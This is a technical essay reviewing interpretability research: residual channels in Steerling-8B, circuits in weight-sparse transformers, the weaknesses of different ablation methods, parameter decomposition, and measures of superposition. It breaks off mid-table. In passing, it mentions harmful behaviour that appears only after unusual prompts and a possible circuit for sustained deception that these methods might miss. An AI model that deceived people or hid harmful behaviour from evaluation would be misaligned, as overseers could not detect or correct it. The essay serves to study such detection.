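Benchmark scores can miss rare behaviour that depends on the residual. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model gets 70% right, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the model needed the residual for one question in a thousand, removing it would change the score by at most 0.1 points, which is too small to detect. Harmful behaviour that appears only after an unusual prompt might not affect the score at all. To look for such cases, researchers could compare predictions with and without the residual on a very large amount of text and read the passages where they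 differ most.

This result has to be reconciled with another experiment, in which Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. The version without it had a clearly higher loss throughout training and scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, compared with 36% for the version with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The company kept the residual.

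As with SoLU's extra LayerNorm, a constraint made the model worse and an unlabelled addition restored its performance. The residual may contain information the concepts can't express, at least in a small model, or it may mainly help the model learn. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* notes that the design lets the training signal flow straight from the output back to the input. Guide Labs blocks that signal from passing through the discovered concepts, so without the residual the earlier layers may learn more slowly. This second explanation would fit the small effect of removing the residual from the finished model.

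### Leakage and labels in Steerling-8B

Even if the residual were zero, a concept's value could carry information that its label doesn't cover. Steerling-8B's supervised concepts have soft values, and the company acknowledges that they can leak in this way. In its example, a "sports" concept might also encode gender. The concept's calculated contribution would then be correct even though its label was incomplete.

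Guide Labs tried to prevent leakage by feeding the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own estimates. It did this for every prediction at first and later for half of them. It phased this out during the final run because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training to predict text could directly change the model's concept estimates, which is usually how leakage arises.

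The company also penalises correlation between the supervised part and the other two parts. This reduces overlap but can't rule it out, since Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even between uncorrelated values. For example, if one value is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first completely determines the second. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting supervised concepts, which is evidence that the concepts respond to the right text, but the fever value would score 100%. A more direct check would be to round the concept values to on or off, using each concept's average strength as its "on" value, and see how much worse the predictions get.

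The discovered concepts need labels before they explain anything. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) labels each concept by the output tokens it promotes most. It found concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for supervised ones, although a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. Labels based on promoted tokens describe how a concept affects the output but don't establish when it is active, so they could miss unrelated uses, as labels based on a neuron's strongest examples can.

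The three channels also don't explain how the model arrived at its concepts. The concept module receives only the final hidden state, after 32 ordinary transformer layers, so two networks that reached the same final state by different routes would get identical explanations. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first computing "Texas" in an early layer. A concept for Austin at the last step could account for the whole prediction without showing that intermediate step. Guide Labs claims only that it can answer specific questions about inputs, concepts and similar training data, not that the entire model is understandable.

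### Do edits to the concepts work?

If predictions depend on the concepts, pushing the model towards one should change the text it generates. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
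|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final run | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brought out the concepts, but it lowered quality enough to perform slightly worse overall than prompting for them. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The concept share was already 85% at that point, so a high share was not enough to make the model controllable through steering. Guide Labs attributed the failure to the absence of steering during training, and improved the results by adding it.

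Little outside evidence exists so far. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four kinds of concept-based language model that its researchers trained from scratch, including one built like Steerling. They altered individual concepts and measured how much the predictions changed in response. The concepts had the weakest causal effect in the Steerling-like model. This was not the released Steerling model, however, and the researchers were proposing a competing design in which the residual cannot interfere with the concept-based part.

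*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used the released Steerling-8B and replaced its concept values with chosen ones. This was part of a wider study, which concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors. The study describes all 33,732 supervised concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs classes only about 8% of them under medicine. The study's interventions test whether people can control the model through named concepts, not how much of the model's behaviour depends on the residual. The evidence on the residual still comes only from Guide Labs.

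## Ablation tests in models trained with few connections

In Steerling-8B, a residual channel collects whatever the concepts don't cover. A model trained with very few connections has no such channel, and researchers try to read its neurons and weights without a dictionary. Its dark matter consists of weights that nobody can describe and activity that the model uses for a task but is missing from a diagram of that task. Researchers look for both by ablation, and their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed part.

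### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

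The team wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the connections are the nonzero weights between them. They gave every node an on/off switch, the same for all prompts, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

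Circuits in a sparse model had roughly 16 times fewer connections than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model (one with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted general text equally well. The circuits were sufficient in the sense that the model could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. They were also necessary, because removing only their nodes severely damaged performance. But neither test shows that the full model does the task in the same way as the circuit.

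For one circuit, the team had more convincing evidence than the ablations, because they used the circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. This circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a nested list. If the full model works this way, it should fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

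The team acknowledges several limits. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, some nodes still had several unrelated roles. Many nodes also carried information in how strongly they were active, which a label like "inside a string" does not explain. The team also does not consider mean ablation a perfect test of faithfulness.

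A task circuit also explains only part of what its nodes do. The main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The remaining 32 may matter for other text.

### Finding a rule for a single weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead of tasks and asked when a weight matters across text like the model's training data.

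The researchers set one weight to zero and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's prediction changed at each token. They collected the tokens that accounted for 90% of the total change and showed them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model wrote short Python rules that are either true or false at each token, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The researchers usually generated 100 candidate rules per weight.

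To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule was true and measured the model's cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE}_f$. They then did the opposite and restored the weight only where the rule was false, which gave $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the original model and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is the increase in loss when the weight is missing everywhere, then

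$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, so $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is 0.0010. The candidate rule is "the token is *import*". Restoring the weight only on those tokens lowers the loss to 2.3404, so recovery is $1 - 0.0004/0.0010 = 0.6$. Restoring it on all other tokens gives 2.3406, so the inverse is 0.4. The score is 0.6 and the rule fails. If the weight also matters on *from*, a rule that covers both words could bring the loss back to 2.3400 and score 1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a similar weight in one of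 OpenAI's sparse models, where the rule "*import* or *from*" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The inverse adds little to the score, although it is meant to catch rules that are too broad. If the weight's effects at different tokens add up, recovery and inverse sum to 1, so the two halves of the score are equal. In the paper's examples, the sum is close to 1. A rule loses nothing for covering tokens on which the weight has no effect. If a weight matters only on *import*, a rule that covers *import* and 40% of all other tokens would still score 1. Only the limit of one half restrains such rules.

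### How many weights pass

The researchers tested weights from the MLP blocks of four models: OpenAI's sparse model for Python code, a sparse model and a dense model that Jacob Drori had trained on simple children's stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

They scored each weight's best rule on the text the language model had seen when it wrote the rule, and again on new text. For the strictest test, which they call robust, they used ten separate samples of new text. A weight passed only if its average score was high enough and clearly above that of an uninterpretable weight.

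| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models is clearest in the robust test because many rules for dense weights worked only on particular samples of text. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models.

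Weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. Among weights whose removal changed the average loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter passed in the sparse models and between 0% and 3% passed in the dense ones. Very few weights in the dense models had effects this large, and none in the Pythia sample did. At one point the paper describes most of the sparse models' high-impact weights as interpretable, which contradicts its figure of a quarter.

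The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for weights that have a single short description, which does not match any of the rates in the table. It is closest to the 20% to 30% that the introduction reports for high-impact weights in sparse models, so it probably should not be read as a share of all nonzero weights. The robust rates are safer figures for that share.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because the explained share would be almost as high if no nonzero weight had a rule. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the total from 99% to 99.15%. The zeros still make the model easier to study.

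### Why most nonzero weights fail

Some of the weights that fail have almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, 66 had effects too small to measure reliably. If removing a weight changes the average loss by less than a millionth, numerical noise can determine its score.

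Negligible weights cannot fully explain the failures, because about three quarters of the high-impact weights in the sparse models also failed. These weights had measurable effects, so either no short rule describes them or the method did not find one.

The method misses some rules. One weight in the circuit for closing strings keeps the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. When the rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, meaning it picked out tokens where the weight mostly did harm. When the rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best score was +0.83. The same weight would have counted as unexplained in the first test and explained in the second. Even the longer rules cannot keep track of a string that opened 50 tokens earlier, or easily express whether a phrase refers to a person.

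The share of weights that passed also depended on the language model. It varied by up to 30 percentage points when the researchers repeated the test with four different language models, and the stronger ones found more successful rules. The sparse models did better than the dense ones with all four, so the comparison between sparse and dense models is much more reliable than any single percentage.

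Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. That is reasonable insofar as the method may miss rules, but the test is also lenient in some ways. For example, one rule in the paper is true if the token is "th", "ode" or "b". This rule may predict very well when a weight matters, but it does not correspond to a concept.

The score can also hide opposing effects, because it uses the total change in loss. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 5 units on *import* tokens and lowers it by 4 units on commas, for a total increase of 1. A rule that covers only *import* then has a recovery of 5 and an inverse of −4, so its score is 5. The rule passes easily, although it omits the commas, where nearly half of the weight's effect occurs.

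Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that even an accurate rule explains only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. In the neuron for speech verbs, some weights raise its activation on "said" and "shouted", while others lower it on "thought" and "believed". They worked this out by looking at the weights' signs and grouping the rules, steps that the score does not measure.

### Pruned circuits that work differently from the model

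Drori repeated OpenAI's main experiments on the models trained on children's stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones at the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that the circuits were unfaithful to the full models. These tests used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation.

In one test, Drori used a nonsensical task. In the normal version, the model sees a name and an action and has to continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The full model had no reason to have learned this task, so pruning must have created the behaviour by removing other nodes. As Drori says, it is somewhat reassuring that the normal task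 needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. But a small circuit with high accuracy does not prove that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

Some nodes also had different roles in pruned circuits than in the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node was active on questions and helped predict question marks. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from statements. A label based on the node's behaviour in the circuit would therefore have been wrong for the full model.

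In the full model, an attention head focuses on the name. The circuit for the pronoun task left out the nodes that compute this attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head copied values from nodes that were active almost only on names.

The clearest failure was on new prompts. Drori pruned on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him" because it refers to Leo. The two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the answer from the first name, or from the second name by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have relied mainly on the second method.

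Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on the same-gender prompts. They had all done well on the prompts used for pruning, so neither their accuracy on those prompts nor their size would have revealed the problem.

LayerNorm made some of this possible. As in the SoLU models, it can scale a weak signal back up. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the rest of the activation is perpendicular to that direction with length 30. The component toward the right answer is then about 0.32 of the vector's total length. If pruning keeps one of the 50 nodes and shrinks the rest of the activation to 0.2, that fraction rises to 0.71. Because the final LayerNorm rescales the vector, the circuit's output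 then favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, even though the circuit keeps only 2% of the original contribution toward that answer.

Drori prevented this by fixing LayerNorm's scale at its value in the full model. In the example, the one remaining node would then contribute only 0.006. With the scale fixed, circuits were much larger at the same loss. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so LayerNorm was not the only cause of the unfaithful circuits.

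Drori also ranked the full model's nodes by how much removing each one alone raised the task loss, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly on this test. Most of the missing nodes were active on all kinds of text and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they keep activations within their normal range, as a constant would, and therefore doubts that a faithful circuit has to include them. In the debate about error nodes, researchers also found it hard to tell useful information from activity that only keeps later layers working normally.

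Drori concludes that these results count against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The per-weight experiment supports this conclusion, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time from the otherwise complete model instead of pruning it, and Drori's sparse model still did much better than the dense one. But OpenAI's 16-fold advantage depends on pruning, so the ratio could be wrong if pruning produces unfaithful circuits more easily in one type of model than in the other. Drori suggests finding a pruning method that passes a better test of faithfulness and then repeating the comparison.

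### What each type of ablation can miss

An ablation has to replace a node's activation with something, and each replacement has its own blind spots.

| Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Zero | The value may be one the node never takes, and the activation vector may shrink |
| The node's average | Contributions that are the same on all text stay in place and go unnoticed |
| Its value on another random text | The nodes may have values that never occur together |
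| A random fraction of its value | Harmful combinations may be too rare to come up |
| The most harmful fraction a search can find | Many trivial effects can add up to a large one |

Zero and mean ablation usually remove everything outside the circuit at once, so they cannot detect nodes that cancel each other. Suppose three nodes contribute to a model's preference for the right answer. Node A adds 2, node B adds 3 and node C subtracts 3, for a total of 2. Setting both B and C to zero leaves the total at 2, so they seem irrelevant. But removing only B lowers the total to −1, and the model chooses the wrong answer.

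Random partial ablation multiplies B and C by separate random numbers between 0 and 1. The total is still 2 on average, but it is negative in about 1 in 18 cases. Adversarial ablation searches for the most harmful combination and quickly finds it, which is to remove B and keep C.

Mean ablation fails in another way if B contributes 3 on every text. Replacing B with its average, also 3, changes nothing, even if the model could not do the task without B. This makes circuits look smaller than they are. For the same reason, mean ablation is useful when researchers only want to know which nodes distinguish one input from another.

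OpenAI's researchers discuss a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that any node outside the circuit can take its value from a random piece of training text without affecting the result. In their early experiments, this standard was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so a circuit would usually look worse than it is.

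That is a good argument about a circuit chosen in advance. But pruning searches a huge number of combinations for those that perform well, so it can find the rare ones where unnatural activations help. Drori's nonsense task is an example, although it used zero ablation. Mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, as Drori acknowledges, but it took about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name.

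Researchers also sometimes replace activations with those from a closely matched prompt. This can miss steps that are the same for both prompts. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Each pair of prompts differs in the variable's type but uses the same variable name. Swapping activations between them therefore does not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model cannot find the type without that part.

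Adversarial ablation is the strictest of these tests, but it can be too strict. Suppose an irrelevant part of the model contains 100 pairs of nodes, and in each pair one node adds 0.1 to a total and the other subtracts 0.1. Random partial ablation typically changes the total by about 0.4. An adversarial search could remove all 100 negative contributions and raise the total by 10, which might make a good explanation fail the test. One way to limit this is to make the search choose a single combination of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the noise in each one.

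### Training against adversarial ablations

A pruning method can apply the stricter tests during its search, not just to the final result. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in parameter decomposition, which splits the weights of an ordinary dense model into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three goals for these parts. They should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

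The first method took too much compute for large models and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needs less compute and uses random partial ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then added adversarial ablations and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

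They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. For example, if $v_c = (1, 0)$ and $u_c = (0, 2)$, the part takes the first number in its input and adds twice that number to the second number in the output. The matrix $\Delta$ contains what the parts leave out.

A separate network estimates how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. If that importance is $g$, the researchers multiply the part by

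$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in place, while one with importance 0 can have any strength between nothing and its full value. During training, the researchers choose some values of $r$ at random and search for others that change the model's output as much as possible. The decomposition has to keep the output close to the original in both cases.

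The leftover matrix $\Delta$ always has importance 0, so the model should still work without it. This is a stricter requirement than in circuit diagrams, where error nodes keep their original values so that the output is exact.

Removing the unimportant parts in many combinations also rules out a kind of fake explanation. A decomposition could contain a separate part for every training text, built to give the right output for that text alone. If researchers removed all the other parts at once, the output would be perfect, but the parts would be a lookup table from which researchers would learn nothing about the model. If they instead left other parts partly switched on, the output would be wrong.

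The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With random partial ablations, the loss was 2.84, which the model had reached after 27% of its training. When the researchers kept only the parts with importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the model had reached after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant parts therefore still help with prediction when some of them remain.

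The network that estimates importance is itself unexplained. Judging by the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The explanation depends on its estimates of which parts matter, although it isn't part of the final computation.

The benefit of adversarial ablation is easiest to see in a single sentence. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small circuit behind this prediction, once by keeping only the selected parts and once by also using random and adversarial ablations during the search. They then tested both circuits in three ways:

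| Circuit | Everything else removed | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit omits the parts that suppress other continuations, although it otherwise looks like an excellent explanation. Some of its parts carry the information that "princess" is female, and the others detect that a pronoun may follow "lost". The circuit also works for "The lady lost". Because of the omission, however, an adversarial ablation can make "her" almost impossible. Random ablation did not reveal this weakness, and a 14-part circuit that the researchers found with random ablation also failed the adversarial test.

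Both circuits gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. A circuit that outperforms its model is a warning sign, because it may have left out computation that makes the answer less likely.

Ordinary ablation can also miss a whole step. In the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant parts of the second layer's attention output at "v" from the full model lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers removed the same parts from a pruned circuit with everything else switched off, the probability stayed at about 1. A researcher who used only that test would conclude that this attention step was unnecessary. With adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021.

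In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that these results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. The doubt is justified for methods that search for the smallest set of nodes with good performance. It applies less directly to circuit diagrams that rank nodes by their estimated effects, because that ranking does not favor combinations of nodes that happen to cancel. Drori expects such diagrams to be more faithful for this reason but would like someone to check.

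The new decomposition is not fully robust either. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed as the adversarial search ran longer. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, when the output barely resembled the original. Some combinations of the parts that the method labels as unimportant can therefore still destroy the model's behaviour. The search on the 150-part circuit ran for only four steps, so 0.443 is not the worst possible result for it.

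Nobody knows how much robustness a faithful explanation needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest it should survive the ablations researchers would realistically perform on inputs they care about. They expect better methods could be much more robust than theirs, but they do not want complete robustness, because a search over ablations can always exploit noise in unused parts of the model. Measuring the unexplained computation therefore requires some judgement about how strong the search should be, since the share of the model that appears to matter grows from a small part to nearly all of it as the search gets stronger.

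Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see an advantage in studying the raw weights of sparse models, because a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective as well as the model. A reader of the post on parameter decomposition raised a related concern. The method favours parts that matter on only a few tokens. This could make it harder to isolate the computation that a safety researcher most wants to find, since a circuit for something like sustained deception might be active on many tokens.

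## Comparing effective dimensionality with and without the constraint

Counting dimensions avoids having to choose what replaces the removed activity, as every ablation requires. Researchers could train one model with a monosemanticity constraint and one without, check that both predict equally well, and count the dimensions each model's activity occupies. If the constrained model's readable units occupy fewer, then either the ordinary model didn't need the extra dimensions, or the constrained model keeps them elsewhere, such as in a residual channel or in activations too small to inspect.

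This argument has two weak points. The usual ways of counting dimensions can't detect superposition, and models that perform equally well can differ in dimensionality for reasons unrelated to readability.

### Counting directions and counting features

The usual counts start from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how the entries of the activation vector vary together across many texts. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

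$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if one direction has all the variance.

Effective rank uses entropy instead. Each eigenvalue becomes a share of the total variance, $q_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

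Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals 10 when ten directions have equal variance, but it gives more weight to weak directions. For example, if one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is 20. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both measures to study how varied language models' answers are, notes that they can disagree when there are many small eigenvalues.

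A few huge activations can make either number very low. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models like this, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without such large activations it took hundreds. If one direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed $1/w_1^2$. For the Qwen-2.5-7B activations that Delisle and Tan studied, this limit is about 1.002, however many features the other directions carry.

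Neither measure can exceed the number of neurons, so neither can detect superposition. Take two neurons that store five features as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. The features are equally common, always have strength 1 and are never active together. The average activation is then zero and the variance is ½ in every direction, so the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12)^2}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = 2$$

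The effective rank is also 2. Random noise in the two neurons would give the same results.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features instead of directions. They train an SAE on a layer with $N$ neurons and calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation across all samples. The number of effective features, $F$, and the superposition measure, $\psi$, are

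$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If the SAE finds one latent for each feature in the pentagon, every share is 1/5. This gives $F = 5$ and $\psi = 2.5$ effective features per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues also considered calculating eigenvalues from the latents, but concluded that this could never identify more than $N$ features. That limit applies to the neurons' activations, but not to latents after a ReLU. In the pentagon, an SAE can activate each latent separately. The covariance matrix of the five latents then has four equal nonzero eigenvalues, so their participation ratio is 4, even though they are computed from only two neurons.

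They interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This works for the pentagon, but $F$ can be much too low when some features are rare. If one of the five features accounts for 96% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only 1.25 and $\psi$ is 0.63. The five features still share two neurons, even though a $\psi$ below 1 is supposed to mean no superposition. $F$ gives little weight to rare features, the kind Olah had in mind when he wrote about dark matter.

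### Testing F on toy models

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features of declining importance into 5 neurons. They varied how rare the features were, which produced different amounts of superposition. They calculated superposition from each toy model's weights and estimated it from the activations of an SAE with 40 latents. The correlation between the two was 0.94. They also applied the weight formula of Elhage and colleagues to the SAE's weights, but it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, where they expected 1 to 4.

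The correlation shows that $\psi$ rises and falls with superposition in these models, but its absolute value also depends on the SAE. In a network of 64 neurons trained on small logic tasks, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, $F$ kept rising because the SAE split features into finer ones. The researchers therefore recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count.

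The paper's result for the language model Pythia-70M also calls for caution, because $F$ for the same MLP layer is 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure. The layer's output has 512 dimensions, so $\psi$ is either about 11 or about 20.

### Dropout, grokking and adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues then measured how $F$ changes under different kinds of training, including dropout, which switches off random neurons. Dropout reduced $F$ by up to 50%. Earlier research had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some are off. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these redundant copies leave less room for other features. Neurons can therefore become less readable while $F$ falls. Accuracy also fell, so the network may have lost features it needed.

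In another experiment, a network learned to add numbers modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and only much later start to solve new ones, a sudden change called grokking. $F$ dropped sharply when this change happened. The network had probably used many features to store individual sums and no longer needed them once it learned a general rule. In this case the lost dimensions do seem to have been unnecessary, although the result comes from a single training run.

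Bereska and colleagues also studied adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, because small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large error. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it could increase or reduce superposition. On tasks with two classes, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features.

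In the image classifier ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers had up to four times as many as before. A researcher who measured only an early layer would have concluded that the network had become simpler.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, came to a different conclusion. In their toy models, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. When they trained SAEs on ResNet-18 models with different amounts of adversarial training, the SAEs had lower reconstruction errors on the more robust models at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis inferred that the more robust models had less superposition, since they could think of no other explanation.

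Another possible explanation is that the activity varies in fewer directions, which would make it easier for a sparse dictionary to reconstruct even without superposition. Measuring the participation ratio of the same layers would help test this. The two studies used different images and different SAEs, so their results need not conflict. But if SAEs generally reconstruct robust networks better, they may capture more of those networks' features, which could raise $F$ without any increase in superposition.

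### What F leaves out

$F$ counts only what the SAE's latents represent. If a layer has ten equally active features and the SAE has learned six of them, $F$ is about 6. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that poor reconstruction can lower the count and that meaningless latents can raise it. This is a serious problem in a search for dark matter, because a constraint that prevents the SAE from capturing four features lowers $F$ just as much as one that makes the model drop them.

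The scale of the activations can have a similar effect, because an L1 penalty zeroes anything below $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a layer has 10 features of strength 1 and 100 features of strength 0.04, all equally common and never active together. The penalty removes the weak features, so $F = 10$. If all activations are ten times as large and $\lambda$ stays the same, the weak features remain and $F$ is about 32, even though the network represents the same features. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires putting their activations on the same scale before training the SAEs, as Gorton and Lewis did.

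The reconstruction error is an ordinary vector, so researchers can also count its dimensions without using latents. They should count them separately because a count for the whole activation can miss a small error. For example, suppose a reconstruction has a variance of 1 in each of 60 directions and the error has a variance of 0.01 in each of 40 others. The participation ratio of the whole activation is about 61, only about 1 more than that of the reconstruction alone, while the error's own ratio is 40. That ratio would be the same if the error were a thousand times smaller, so researchers also need to report the error's size and its effect on the model's predictions.

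### Equal performance with 14 or 54 dimensions

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, August 2026) shows how much dimensionality can vary between models of equal quality. Oskin trained 12-layer language models the size of GPT-2 small. In ordinary models of this kind, the early and middle layers compute mostly in directions nearly perpendicular to those the output layer reads its prediction from. Oskin tried to impose this arrangement with a penalty that kept the first six layers perpendicular to the final prediction and aligned the last six with it. With the penalty alone, six of eight training runs diverged.

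Oskin then inserted a fixed rotation between the two halves of the network. A dense rotation mixes all 768 numbers in the activation vector, while a sparse one acts on pairs of neighbouring numbers, turning $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Rotating a vector doesn't change its participation ratio, so any difference in dimensionality must come from how the models learned to work with the rotation. For comparison, Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer to align with the final prediction.

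The table gives the average participation ratio over the first seven layers, with the range across runs in brackets. LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Usable runs | Participation ratio | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 26.6% | 19.2 |
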